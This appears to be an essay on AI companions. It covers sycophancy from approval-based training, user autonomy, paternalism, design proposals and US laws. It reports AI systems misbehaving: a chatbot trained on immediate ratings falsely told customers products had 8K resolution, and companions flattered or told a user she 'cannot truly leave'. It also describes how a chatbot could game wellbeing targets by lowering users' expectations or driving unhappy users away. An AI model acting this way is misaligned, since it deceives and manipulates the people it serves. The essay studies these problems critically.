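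Khader's example is Lydia, a lawyer and a woman of colour who straightens her hair and suppresses her irritation because her career depends on it. Suppose she has come to enjoy some of this. A ban on such practices might help women like her in the long run, but it would take away something she cares about, and a theory that counts the new options as a gain in autonomy makes that loss hard to see. Khader is not writing about AI, but her argument easily applies to AI companions. A disabled woman who rarely leaves home and relies on her companion for most of her social contact has fewer alternatives than Tom. On a constitutive account, an official could say that her choice was less autonomous than his and deserved less respect.

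Oshana accepts that strong paternalistic intervention is sometimes justified. Stoljar replies that her view supports only offering people options, never forcing them to use any. Mackenzie divides autonomy into having real opportunities, having the skills to govern oneself, and regarding oneself as entitled to decide, so a person could lack opportunities and still be fully able to choose. Khader answers that Mackenzie must then explain why people's own decisions should outweigh extra opportunities when the two conflict. Khader thinks it would be simpler to describe missing opportunities as a lack of opportunity rather than a lack of autonomy.

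For companions, Khader's suggestion seems right. Tom has lost opportunities as well as his friends, whether or not he is autonomous, and saying so does not imply that somebody else should decide for him. Her objection does not apply to Westlund's account, because readiness to answer critics is a disposition in the person rather than a feature of society. Nor does it count against the causal claim that constant agreement weakens people's ability to reflect, which is an empirical question. The objection is mainly a warning about coercing users, and a company could stop its companion from making people feel guilty for leaving without judging whether those people were autonomous.

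### What it would mean for training to favour comfort

To say that training favours comfort over relational autonomy is to make a claim about which replies it makes more common. As before, let $r(y)$ be the reward model's score for a reply $y$, and $k$ the strength of training. Let $a(y)$ be the reply's effect on the user's autonomy over the following months, measured by something that one of these accounts treats as relevant, such as how readily the user engages with criticism. It follows from the earlier formula for training that the average effect on autonomy changes with $k$ at the rate

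$$\frac{d}{dk}\,E_k[a] = \mathrm{Cov}_k(a, r)$$

The covariance on the right is positive if the replies that score well also tend to support autonomy, and negative if they tend to weaken it. Training on approval therefore favours comfort over relational autonomy when the covariance is negative and replies score well because they comfort people.

Suppose that a chatbot is equally likely to agree with Tom or to ask him what his friends would say. Tom gives agreement a score of 2 and the question a 0. Agreement changes his autonomy by −1 and the question changes it by +1, so the average effect before training is zero. Training on his scores at a strength of 0.5 raises the share of agreement to 73% and lowers the average effect to −0.46. But if Tom enjoyed good questions and gave them a 3, the same training would cut agreement to 38% and raise the average effect to +0.24, even though nobody had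 measured his autonomy.

Ratings can therefore correlate with autonomy, but they don't measure it. Suppose Tom has a twin who uses the same companion, likes the same replies and gives the same ratings. The twin still has dinner every week with three friends who tell him when he is being ridiculous, and he takes them seriously. On Westlund's and Oshana's accounts, the twins may differ greatly in autonomy, but no one could detect the difference from their ratings alone.

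Manzini and colleagues draw a related distinction between the preferences people reveal by clicking or rating and those they would have if fully informed and given time to deliberate. But even if Tom's rating were informed and carefully considered, a company would learn from it only that he approves of a reply. The company would not learn whether he still had anyone who might disagree with him, or what he would say if they did.

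## When is comfort the right thing to give, and who should decide?

A company worried about Tom might train his companion to agree with him less. But it would first need good reason to think comfort was wrong for him, and comfort is often the right thing to give.

### The case for comfort

Relief is part of wellbeing. Other things being equal, an evening without dread is better than one with it, just as a painkiller is useful even if the headache may return next week. Long-term benefits also matter less for some people because they have fewer years left. A woman of 90 who enjoys telling an AI companion about her late husband has little reason to give that up for social skills she might use in five years.

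Distress can also stop people from thinking clearly. If the woman in the opening case has not slept for two nights, she will probably handle a frank conversation with the man badly. For *The AI Amplifier Effect*, Pang, Wang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 30 people, recruited mainly through the Chinese platform Rednote, who had been in intimate relationships with AI for 1 to 58 months. One woman with a similar problem had modelled her companion on a man she had a crush on, and cursed at it because the real man never contacted her first. Over time she calmed down and realised that nothing would come of the crush.

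Other interviewees described broader benefits in their lives. One said she got on better with her human partner after the companion relieved her stress. Another started with a companion that imitated her violent ex-partner and gradually turned it into a guide. She had considered suicide after the break-up, but now felt confident and had learned to stay calm when people complained to her at work.

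These accounts seem to conflict with the trials, which mostly found no lasting benefit on average. But the trials mainly enrolled people who had not sought out a companion, whereas Pang and colleagues accepted only people in a continuing relationship with one. Their interviews would therefore have left out anyone who had tried a companion and got nothing from it. Heartbreak also tends to ease with time, so some interviewees may have credited the companion with a recovery that would have happened anyway.

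For some people, a companion is the only help available when they need it. Gawel (2026), in *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support*, reports that almost half of adults with severe psychological distress who use generative AI turn to it for help. Lee, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT*, interviewed 13 people with AI companions. Six had histories of trauma, and eight volunteered that they were autistic or had ADHD, which they considered a key reason a companion suited them. Telling someone to ring a friend is poor advice if they have no friend to ring or find ringing people especially hard.

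Clinicians see value in this kind of comfort but worry about its longer-term effects. A therapist told TechRadar that "being heard and accepted, even by a machine, can be meaningful", a remark the article uses as its title. In Psychiatric Times' *Uses and Abuses of Chatbot Companionship* (2026), the psychiatrist Allen Frances and his co-author recommend AI companions for housebound people, older adults, and people who need to practise conversation. They also warn that replacing human company with an AI companion may make it harder to return to people. One of Pang's interviewees had a therapist who first suggested that she talk to an AI to calm down, and later advised her not to rely on it too much.

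### Compared with what?

An hour with a companion might replace an hour with a friend, watching television or lying awake. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the hour is worth 3 to someone tonight if spent with the companion, 5 with a friend, 1 watching television and −1 lying awake. The companion then leaves them 2 worse off than the friend would, but 2 better off than television and 4 better off than lying awake.

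If the hours that don't replace a friend are split evenly between television and lying awake, they bring an average gain of 3. Let $f$ be the share of hours that do replace a friend. The companion breaks even when

$$-2f + 3(1-f) = 0$$

which gives an $f$ of 0.6, so it does some good overall unless it replaces a friend more than 60% of the time. But an evening together also keeps a friendship going. If that is worth another 10 over the following year, each evening taken from a friend costs 12, and the break-even share falls to 20%. The verdict therefore depends on both what the companion replaces and how far ahead we look.

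The trials described earlier fit this picture, since chatbots compared well with YouTube but badly with a fellow student. Most regular users probably have time for both a companion and their friends. In the survey of 404 such users by Liu and colleagues, only 15% logged on every day and more than 90% kept their sessions under an hour, according to MIT Media Lab's *Supportive?*

A company deciding how to train its chatbot has a narrower choice, between a reassuring reply and some other reply, because the woman will have a chatbot tonight either way. Much of the case for comfort supports giving her something to talk to at three in the morning, but that doesn't mean the chatbot should agree with her. It can be kind about her fear while admitting that it can't know what the man feels.

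### Different effects on different people

Pang and colleagues propose that a companion intensifies the user's existing state of mind, because even its objections stay within limits the user has set or allowed. They call this the AI Amplifier Effect. They say three things influence whether the result is good or bad: whether the user came to recover or to avoid people, whether they notice how the companion affects the rest of their life, and whether they talk to other users who can offer an outside view. One experienced user made a point of contacting others who seemed to have shut themselves away with their companions.

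The interviewee whose therapist changed course had the worst experience. She said she had become selfish and got upset whenever anyone disagreed with her. Her partner, friends and therapist had all noticed a change for the worse. She had also used AI to simulate her pet, and now wanted to get rid of her real dog. She rejected her therapist's advice because, she said of the companion, "he must be on my side". Another woman, who was already quick to admit fault, constantly apologised to a companion that demanded commitments from her.

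A companion can evidently ease one problem while making another worse. At least eight interviewees said that relying on AI had made them less motivated to see friends and family. They included the woman who got over her crush and a man who felt that his companion had helped him heal from being bullied at school.

Pang and colleagues did not measure anyone's state of mind beforehand, so they had to infer it after hearing how each relationship turned out. The interviewees also used different products, which may explain some of the differences between them. The four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues is better evidence that people react differently to similar chatbots, since only about a quarter of those given a friendly one came to want it more while liking it less. But friendliness also made that pattern more common, so the technology's design matters as well as the user's state of mind, and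 Pang and colleagues go too far when they call it "agnostic".

Psychologists do not agree on what to call the bad outcomes. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of robots and chatbots, published in *Addictive Behaviors Reports* by a team led by Onour Impram and Attila Szabo. The team concluded that the studies established neither true attachment nor a distinct behavioural addiction. In attachment theory, a person wants to stay close to an attachment figure, turns to it when distressed, uses it as a secure base for exploring the world, and suffers when separated from it. The woman in the opening case turns to the chatbot when distressed, but it isn't a secure base for her, because she never goes on to talk to the man. Seeking reassurance from a chatbot is not enough to count as addiction, which would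 require something like loss of control, neglect of other priorities, or continued use despite real harm.

The review covers only 12 studies, and the researchers describe that set as incomplete because they had lost the records of their original search and had to check each study again. Other work supports their caution, though. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating*, another review, notes that chatbot addiction has no official diagnosis, and Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025) question the idea of ChatGPT addiction altogether in *People are not becoming “AIholic”*. In contrast, *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* draws on Reddit users who report symptoms resembling those of addiction.

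AI companions may be harmful even if no one has proved that they cause a disorder. For example, someone can lose interest in their friends without meeting the criteria for any diagnosis. A diagnosis also wouldn't settle who should decide when comfort is right, since adults with addictions still make most of their own choices.

### Two changes that users fought

Replika removed erotic roleplay in February 2023. Liberty House Clinic's *AI companions and emotional dependency* attributes the change to a ruling by Italy's data protection authority. Users said their companions had died, and moderators of the Replika forum on Reddit pinned suicide hotlines to the page. The company later restored the feature for existing users, partly because of the protests.

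The second case involved a general chatbot. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu. After an outcry, it restored GPT-4o for paying users within days, then retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026. Lee and colleagues began their research after seeing how people with AI companions reacted to GPT-5. They studied a Reddit forum with more than 75,000 members, surveyed 43 people and held the 13 interviews. Participants found changes by the companies more disruptive than pressure from friends, family or public opinion. Some wrote instructions to bring back the old personality, or moved their companion to another company's chatbot. One of Pang's interviewees said a different update seemed to have replaced her lover with "a customer service representative wearing his face".

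Such grief isn't proof that the companions were good for people or that people had become dependent on them. People protest when they lose something good, but also when they lose something they can't do without. If people who benefited and people who became dependent are equally likely to complain, we can't tell from a complaint which group someone belongs to.

Many users probably belong to both. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection* cites a survey of 123 Replika users in which those who rated the relationship more highly also showed more signs of dependence, including withdrawal symptoms. The GPT-4o protests are especially hard to interpret because OpenAI had withdrawn a flattering update to that model in April 2025. Users may have missed its warmth, its flattery, or a personality they knew. Some of the anger was also about losing the model without notice or a say, which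 is a reasonable complaint whether or not the companion was good for them.

Protests also don't show how the average user feels. Liberty House Clinic cites a study that found emotional distress in about 16% of the Reddit posts and comments that followed Replika's change. People who didn't mind the change, or who were relieved to have a reason to stop, had less motivation to post. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief Following the Alteration or Loss of Companion*, a systematic review, found links between such changes, users' earlier vulnerabilities and distress, but no evidence that one caused another.

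Following users over time might help to tell the explanations apart. *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable*, an editorial, suggests distinguishing an understandable response to loss from a lasting inability to adapt that interferes with daily life, though researchers have yet to test this distinction. A company could also introduce a change to a random half of its users first and compare the two halves for several months. If the users who lost the old companion ended up better off, the companion had probably been bad for them. If they stayed worse off, either the companion had been helping them or losing it had done lasting harm.

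### Who may overrule an adult?

Everyone who might decide what is good for a user in the longer term has some disadvantage. The woman knows her own life best, but she wants to feel better tonight. The company has a record of all forty evenings, but has heard only her side and may profit from another. A good therapist would know more, but many users don't have one. A government has to write one rule for millions of people. According to TechRadar, China's rules, in force since July 2026, forbid AI tools to "excessively cater to users" or damage their real relationships. Somebody still has to decide what counts as excessive, and the right answer for Tom may be wrong for a man who can't leave his house.

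The evidence is too weak to identify which individuals need protection. In the transcripts that Nguyen and colleagues studied, signs relevant to overreliance appeared in 63.2% of conversations and visible harm in 10.5%. Suppose a company cut off everyone who showed such signs. Even if all the visible harm fell within that group, it would affect at most

$$\frac{10.5}{63.2} \approx 17\%$$

of the conversations. In the other 83% or more, the company would be taking away a companion without any visible harm to justify it, although some harm may not show up in transcripts.

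Declining to flatter someone is also different from overruling them. A friend who says "you'll have to ask him" has not taken any choice away from the woman. A company has to train its chatbot to reply in some way, so it will influence her even if it tries to leave everything to her. The charge of paternalism is more serious when the company removes an option she wants, or steers her without telling her.

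The table sets out four tests that a company or regulator might apply.

| Test | Question to settle | Likely answer for the woman's nightly reassurance |
|---|---|---|
| Present consent | Does she want this now? | Continue |
| Later endorsement | Will she be glad of it when she looks back? | Continue only if she will |
| Informed preference | Would she choose it if she knew the likely effects and had time to think? | Probably be franker with her |
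| Serious harm | Is it likely to injure her badly? | Leave the choice to her |

Relying on what people consent to at the time protects adults from officials and companies that think they know better. This approach fails when people would reject their own choice the next morning. The woman agrees to each of the forty evenings, but she probably would not have agreed to all forty in advance.

Asking whether the user later approves works better for the lonely man who resents it when his companion urges him to ring his sister and is grateful afterwards. But the companion may itself cause the gratitude. One of Pang's interviewees began by giving her companion strict instructions, then dropped them because giving it any orders felt like bullying. The companion had told her that she "cannot truly leave". If she says in a year that she is glad she stayed, that is weak evidence that staying was good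 for her, because the companion helped form her judgement.

Two opposite policies can also both pass the test. Suppose Tom would be glad, after a year with an agreeable companion, that it agreed with him, but after a year with an argumentative one, he would be glad that it argued. He would then endorse whichever one the company chose. Asking former users instead would reduce the companion's influence on the answers, but people who quit are more likely to have been unhappy with it.

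Informed preference avoids that problem because it relies on what someone would choose before the companion had changed them. But nobody can tell the woman what another forty evenings will do to her in particular. Knowledge may not be enough, either. One interviewee sensed that her companion's words might be deceptive and was still moved by them. The test is also easy to abuse. A housebound woman could read all the research and still prefer her companion, and an official could insist that she would choose differently if she really understood.

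A rule that permits limits only to prevent serious harm protects her from that official. It doesn't protect Tom, who lost four friends by repeatedly declining their invitations, because no single evening did him serious harm. Limits can also cause harm, as the hotlines on the Replika forum suggest.

These tests work better when each is used for a different decision. Present consent should normally settle whether an adult may keep using a companion, except in cases of serious harm. Informed preference is a better guide to how the chatbot should reply by default, because the company has to choose some default and the user can still ask for something else. What former users say can help the company check that choice. An opt-in mode for franker replies would raise even fewer objections, but it would help only the users who chose it.

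### Children and teenagers

The presumption in favour of present consent is much weaker for minors. They are still learning how to make up after a quarrel or cope with rejection, and they have less experience to judge what they might be missing. Later endorsement is also less reliable, because a companion used throughout adolescence may help shape the adult who looks back on it. Parents can decide some of this for a child, but a teenager may be confiding in a companion because of trouble at home.

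It is therefore reasonable to restrict minors' use on weaker evidence of harm than would justify restricting an adult's, but their comfort still matters. Character.AI capped use by under-18s at two hours a day and moved to ban their open-ended chats, after the mother of a 14-year-old who had died by suicide sued the company. Psychiatric Times reports that young users filled forums with grief about "losing the only 'person' who listens". As with Replika, the protests don't show whether the companion was good for them, but they do suggest that some teenagers had nobody else to talk to. A ban alone would not change that, so a company that withdraws a companion from teenagers should do so gradually and help them find a person to talk to.

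### People in crisis

Someone who is suicidal or losing touch with reality may be unable to weigh their long-term wellbeing against immediate relief. The risk of serious harm can then justify overriding their requests, at least for a while. But they need comfort more than most users do, and a chatbot that ended the conversation might take away the only company they had.

They don't need agreement with the belief that is putting them in danger. Frances and his co-author warn that companions designed to affirm can reinforce suicidal feelings and psychotic beliefs. A chatbot can tell a frightened man that it is sorry he is in such pain without agreeing that his family would be better off without him. It should also help him reach a person who can stay with him, and should not wait for him to calm down first. Once the danger has passed, he is entitled to the same say over his companion as any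 other adult.

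## How could a companion be designed and governed for the longer term?

A company might decide that its chatbot should be franker by default with the woman in the opening case. It would then need a training signal that rewards frankness, because people who rate replies straight away tend to reward reassurance. Waiting weeks for their ratings would slow training and require letting the chatbot give real people bad advice to learn which advice was bad.

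### Rating advice after seeing where it leads

*RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation) avoids the wait by simulating what happens next. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested it mainly in an imaginary shop, where one language model played the customer and a smaller one was the chatbot in training. They collected each piece of feedback in four steps.

1. The customer needs a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and asks the chatbot about three products. Only the chatbot can see the full specifications.
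2. The customer buys one of the products, or nothing.
3. A simulator shows the customer whether the purchase has the feature.
4. The customer compares two such visits and picks the one with the better service.

The researchers then trained the chatbot on these choices in the usual way. Training on immediate feedback skips the third step, so the customer prefers whichever visit ended more hopefully.

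To check the results, Liang and colleagues calculated how well each customer actually did. A purchase without the needed feature scored −1, and no purchase scored 0. A suitable purchase scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so someone who paid $1,500 when a suitable product was available for $1,000 scored 0.67. The table shows the results for one model, with ratings converted to a scale from −1 to 1.

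| When the customer gave feedback in training | Average rating | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Straight after the conversation | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After the simulated outcome | 0.41 | +0.18 |

The ratings of the chatbot trained on immediate feedback rose throughout training while its true utility fell. It learned to tell the customer that televisions had 8K resolution when none did, while the chatbot trained with hindsight said that none had it.

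The simulator doesn't have to be very accurate. If customers rate a chatbot before they know the outcome, it can get higher ratings by raising their hopes. In RLHS, the simulator predicts the outcome without seeing what the chatbot said, so exaggeration can't improve the predicted outcome. When Liang and colleagues used the small chatbot's own model as the simulator, true utility was still positive, at 0.12.

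They also tested the two kinds of chatbot on 200 people, who had to shop for a product with a given feature. Straight after the conversation, people rated the two almost equally, at 3.74 out of 5 for the one trained on immediate feedback and 3.69 for the one trained with hindsight. Once people learned whether the product was suitable, the first chatbot's rating fell to 2.65, while the second's barely changed, at 3.71. 64% of the first chatbot's users regretted their decision, compared with 23% of the second's. A company that surveyed customers only straight after the conversation would have had no reason to choose the honest chatbot, which was trained with hindsight.

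How far ahead the simulation must look depends on how quickly the later effects fade. Liang and colleagues prove that if a rater sees $N$ steps into the future, the difference in value between two courses of events can be wrong by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1} R}{1-\gamma}$$

where $\gamma$ is the weight of each step relative to the one before, and $R$ is the gap between the best and worst that any single step can be. Suppose that each step is a week, $\gamma$ is 0.9, and a week can be worth anything from −1 to 1. Five weeks of hindsight could then leave an error of up to 10.6, which is more than enough to reverse the ranking of two replies that differ by 6. A year of hindsight would reduce the maximum error to less than 0.1. These are worst cases, but they suggest that a short look ahead guarantees little when the effects are slow.

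Hindsight is harder to use with a companion than in a shop. Whether a television has 8K resolution is a matter of fact, but a simulator that tried to show the woman her next month would have to guess how the man feels from her account alone. The customer's requirement was also fixed before the conversation began, whereas a companion can change what its user wants. After enough evenings of reassurance, the woman might look back on her waiting and approve of it. Hindsight would correct her false expectations, but the chatbot would already have shaped how she judges the outcome.

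Liang and colleagues found similar results for restaurant recommendations and course advice, which have the same structure as the shop. They also tested whether honesty learned in the shop carried over to other tasks. On a standard test of sycophancy, where lower is better, the original model scored 0.685, the one trained on immediate feedback 0.700 and the one trained with hindsight 0.667. The improvement with hindsight is encouraging but small. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that situations with many stages would need simulations that adapt as events unfold.

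### Three signals that look further ahead

Anderson and colleagues propose three signals for training the optional wellbeing mode they want companies to offer.

The easiest measure for developers to use is a set of markers they can score on a single reply. For example, a reply might help the user tolerate not knowing, invite them to consider the other person's view, or offer sympathy without endorsing their version of events. Psychologists have linked such things to wellbeing, but researchers would still have to show that replies with these markers improve users' lives. Otherwise, developers might only be training the chatbot to sound like a therapist.

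The second is a model that reads part of a conversation and predicts the eventual outcome. Developers need conversations with known outcomes to train it, but once trained, it can score new ones immediately.

The signal that is hardest to collect comes from comparing whole conversations by their results. Developers would rank a conversation that left someone with less regret above one that left them wishing they had seen the problem sooner. Developers would not need to work out which reply made the difference, but this method requires people to report back over weeks or months.

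The second signal raises an obvious worry, which is that the chatbot could learn to please the predictor. Anderson and colleagues suggest a technique called potential-based reward shaping, which pays the chatbot for progress without changing what counts as success. If $\Phi(s)$ is the predictor's estimate at stage $s$, the chatbot receives an extra reward for moving from $s$ to the next stage, $s'$, of

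$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Suppose the company gives a reward of 1 if the woman has talked to the man within a month and 0 if she hasn't, and let $\gamma$ be 1. At the start, the predictor estimates a 20% chance that she will. A reassuring reply that lowers the estimate to 10% gives the chatbot an extra reward of −0.1 that same evening, while a reply that helps her plan what to say, and raises the estimate to 50%, gives it 0.3. At the end of the month, the method sets the estimate to zero, so the extra rewards add up to −0.2 whatever the chatbot did. The ranking of strategies therefore depends only on whether she talks to him.

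A poor predictor can therefore slow learning, but in theory it can't change which strategy is best. This holds only while the company keeps collecting the real outcome. If the company saved money by training on the predictions alone, the chatbot could be rewarded for raising the predictions without improving the outcome. Anderson and colleagues also stress that shaping doesn't determine what the goal should be. If the man is violent, rewarding the chatbot for getting her to confront him would be dangerous, and shaping would only help it learn to do so faster.

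### How a chatbot could game a long-term target

A chatbot can earn a thumbs-up with flattery more easily than it can raise a user's score on a wellbeing survey a month later, but it could still raise that score without helping the user. For example, it might persuade users to expect less from their friends, so that they report being satisfied with very little. Carroll and colleagues proved for simple cases that a longer horizon can increase a system's incentive to make people easier to please.

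It could also drive unhappy users away. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60 of a company's 100 users rate their lives at 8 out of 10 and the other 40 rate theirs at 3. The average is 6. If 30 of the unhappy users find the chatbot cold, leave and don't answer the survey, the average among the remaining users rises to about 7.3, although nobody's life has improved. The company can avoid this misleading result by surveying everyone given the chatbot, including those who left, but people who have deleted an app rarely answer its questionnaires.

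Anderson and colleagues would therefore train a companion for several goals at once, including truthfulness and the user's ability to act for themselves, and set explicit limits on manipulation and unjustified agreement. They would use follow-up surveys first for evaluation, and for training only after researchers had validated them. Established questionnaires such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale could measure wellbeing across a whole study, alongside questions about the particular decision a user was facing. This combination makes the measures harder to game, but the company still has to decide how much weight to give each goal.

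Follow-up also raises a privacy problem. To learn which replies helped the woman, a company would have to connect what she typed at midnight with what happened in her relationship afterwards. That record would reveal more than either part alone, and it would also describe the man, who never agreed to this. Anderson and colleagues accept the objection and want follow-up to be voluntary and to collect as little as possible. They add that companies already shape people's lives by optimising for engagement, without anyone auditing the results.

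Voluntary follow-up may miss the users who matter most, since someone who hides a companion from a partner is unlikely to agree to answer questions about it. A company that only wants to choose between two versions of a chatbot needs to know which version each person had and how they were doing later, but it doesn't need to read their conversations.

### Designing the product

Anderson and colleagues argue that chatbots now act only as compliant concierges, even when the user needs something else. They would let people choose between a concierge that does what they ask, a collaborator that thinks a problem through with them, and a coach that challenges them. When the chatbot disagreed, it would briefly explain why, citing the user's own goals or the evidence, and the user could overrule it or switch roles.

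The chatbot would also watch for patterns across conversations, such as repeatedly asking for reassurance, losing sleep, or relying on the chatbot for everyday decisions. On the tenth evening, it might point out to the woman that she had asked the same question nine times and offer to help her work out what to say to the man. It would give stronger advice or suggest outside help only if gentler steps failed. This would address much of the concern about paternalism, because she could see what the chatbot was doing and stop it.

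Some people would rather make all these changes in the product than in the model's training, because that is quicker. Anderson and colleagues reply that a model trained for approval would keep acting against its instructions. Tests by Kirk and colleagues partly support this, since simulated users could undo written instructions much more easily than a change inside the model.

A companion can also be warm without claiming to need the user or to understand them better than anyone else, and it can let them leave without pressure, as Flourish does. Judging by Kirk and colleagues' four-week trial, reducing warmth may spare some users a painful attachment, but it shouldn't be expected to make them happier.

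When a companion encourages someone to talk to other people, it should probably be specific. "Have you thought of talking to a friend?" is easy to ignore and may hurt someone who has no friends. Helping the woman draft her first sentence to the man is more promising, given the results of Dunn's experiment on difficult conversations.

Break reminders and warnings depend on users wanting to stop when told they should. Eom, Renner and Chinn (2026) question this assumption in *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality*, based on interviews with 20 people who had used companions for four months to five years. The interviewees recognised the risks but carried on, managing their own use as best they could. Safety features had made some of them feel stigmatised. They opposed both a ban and having no restrictions at all, and complained that companies avoided responsibility for harm. Their accounts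 help explain how a badly worded warning feels, but a sample of articulate volunteers from companion forums can't show how many people a good warning would help.

Better evidence supports limits that people set for themselves, though it comes from the social media experiment by Allcott and colleagues. A companion app could offer such limits without forcing anyone to stop, but the experiment gives little reason to expect them to make people happier.

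Memory is harder to get right, because a companion that remembers enough to notice patterns can also use old confidences to keep someone attached. *Relic and Gumi* (Verì, 2026) describes a companion, Gumi, that is meant to recall only what the user has confirmed it may remember. Each memory has an expiry date and limits on how often Gumi may bring it up, and users can correct or delete it. The system stores safety concerns separately, where researchers can see them but Gumi can't mention them. Gumi can also decide not to send a message, and the design treats this as a valid outcome, not a missed chance to re-engage the user.

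Verì's trial of Gumi lasted about a month and had two participants, including Verì. Neither showed signs of dependence, but the trial was too small to show whether the design prevents it. Verì doesn't claim that Gumi improves anyone's health, and parts of the system were unfinished.

Teenagers' accounts suggest that how people leave a companion deserves as much attention as how they use it. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* drew on 3,930 Reddit posts that a classifier judged likely to come from teenagers. Some posters described guilt, obligation or grief towards a companion they knew was artificial. The study recommends letting users take their data with them and giving them emotional as well as technical help to leave. For instance, a companion could accept a goodbye, offer a copy of the conversations, and suggest cutting down gradually if stopping at once would be too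 hard.

The table sets out how much evidence there is for each measure.

| Design measure | Best evidence so far | Known effect on users' later lives |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a role such as coach | Proposal | Unknown |
| Less relationship-seeking warmth | Four-week randomised trial | Less attachment, no clear change in emotional health |
| Goodbyes without pressure | Single-session experiments | Unknown, though people leave sooner |
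| Help preparing for a real conversation | Randomised experiment | People were more likely to have the conversation |
| Limits that users set themselves | Randomised trial on social media | Less use; effect for companions unknown |
| Memory that users confirm and control | Pilot with two people | Unknown |
| Help with leaving | Proposal based on users' accounts | Unknown |

Companies could fill most of these gaps with randomised comparisons among their own users. The measures may also interact. For example, a coach that remembers nothing can't tell when a user is asking their fortieth question.

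### What developers have said they aim for

OpenAI's August 2025 statement, *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*, said the company cared less about how long people spent using ChatGPT than about whether they did what they came for. The company also introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions. If someone asked whether to leave a partner, ChatGPT was supposed to help them think it through without deciding for them, which would suit the woman in the opening case quite well.

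That October, OpenAI said it would add emotional reliance to the standard safety tests for its future models. It also reported that an update to GPT-5 had reduced unwanted replies in this area by about 80% in real use. In difficult test conversations, clinicians found that the updated model gave 42% fewer unwanted answers than GPT-4o. These are substantial changes in what the chatbot wrote, judged against OpenAI's own guidelines. They don't show whether users became less reliant on it or saw more of their friends.

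Anthropic's constitution, a document it uses to train Claude, addresses the conflict directly. The January 2026 version says that Claude should be engaging only in the way a trusted person who cares about us is, someone we return to because they add something to our lives and not out of compulsion. Claude may give emotional support, but should show that it cares about the person having other sources of support. Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. This resembles the test of informed preference and has the same weakness, because Claude has to guess what the woman would endorse from what she has told it. The constitution states Anthropic's intentions but reports no results for users.

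Character.AI's ban on open-ended chats for under-18s, in place since November 2025, is a cruder but firmer measure. Outsiders can check whether such a ban is in place more easily than they can check what a company's reward model favours. The ban still depends on the company identifying users under 18, and it doesn't protect adults such as Tom.

### What the laws regulate

A law can require a companion to disclose that it is an AI, respond when a user is in crisis, limit the time users spend with it, or avoid making them dependent on it. It could also restrict what the company optimises for. The first American laws on companions mostly cover disclosure and crises.

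California's SB 243, *Companion chatbots* (California Legislature, 2025), took effect in January 2026. Companies must tell users they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might otherwise be misled, and must always tell users they know to be minors. By default, they must also remind known minors at least every three hours to take a break. They must have a published protocol for suicidal users, which includes referring them to a crisis service, and from July 2027 they must report each year how many crisis referrals they made. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

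New York's shorter law has been in force since November 2025. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025) requires that every user be told they are not communicating with a human, at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours after that. The opening notice need not appear more than once a day. The New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025) adds a duty to detect suicidal statements and refer the user to a crisis service.

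A second New York law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, goes much further for minors. The New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026) bans a dozen kinds of feature, including flattery, emotional appeals, and suggestions that the companion has human emotions or a personal relationship with the user.

| What the law regulates | California's SB 243 | New York, in force now | New York, for minors from 2027 |
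|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Yes, if users might be misled, and always for known minors | Yes, for everyone | Bans deception about being human or sentient |
| Crisis response | Yes | Yes | Bans content that promotes self-harm, but adds no new protocol |
| Time spent | Break reminders for known minors | No, the repeated notice is only a disclosure | No |
| Dependence | No | No | Partly, by banning flattery, emotional appeals and encouragement to isolate oneself |
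| Optimisation target | No | No | Only where engagement overrides safety guardrails |

The two laws in force would do little for the woman, because she knows that the chatbot is an AI, isn't suicidal, and rarely talks to it for long. Few of the regular companion users whom Liu and colleagues surveyed would ever see a three-hour reminder, and Cheng and colleagues found that an AI label doesn't weaken the effect of flattery. Disclosure is still worthwhile because people are entitled to know what they are talking to.

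She might not be covered in New York, where the State Senate defines an AI companion as a system designed to simulate a sustained relationship by doing several things together, including asking unprompted questions about emotions. A general chatbot that only answers her questions may fall outside that definition. California's definition is broader and covers a system that can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship over time, even if the company sells it for another purpose. New York's 2027 law is broader still and applies to almost any chatbot that holds an ongoing conversation, apart from narrow business tools.

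According to BillTrack50's *Companion chatbots* (2025), an earlier version of California's SB 243 would have stopped companies from using unpredictable rewards that encourage excessive engagement. The final law has no such clause, but these rewards are a reasonable target, given the research on rats and unpredictable cues.

The 2027 law comes closest to regulating short-term comfort itself, but some of its bans could hinder better designs. It bars a companion from using personal information that a minor shared more than twelve hours earlier or in a previous session. This would stop a companion from exploiting old confidences, but apparently also from noticing that a 15-year-old had asked for the same reassurance every night for a month. The ban on implying a professional relationship or the role of an authority figure might rule out a companion that acts as a coach. A companion that asked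 a lonely teenager how they felt about calling a friend could break the rule against unprompted questions about emotions.

The law also doesn't define flattery, and researchers who measure it have to choose which humans to compare a chatbot with. The state attorney general can make more detailed rules and seek up to $25,000 per violation. Adults may still use the banned features, but only after the company has checked that they aren't minors, so an adult who wants an affectionate companion may have to prove their age.

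California has also added rules for children. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that the bills Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September include limits on chatbot sessions. Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, reports that another bill requires developers to assess the risks to children, show what they have done about them and submit to an independent audit. Levy also reports that eight states sued OpenAI in October under older consumer protection laws, accusing it of hurting children and deceiving adults.

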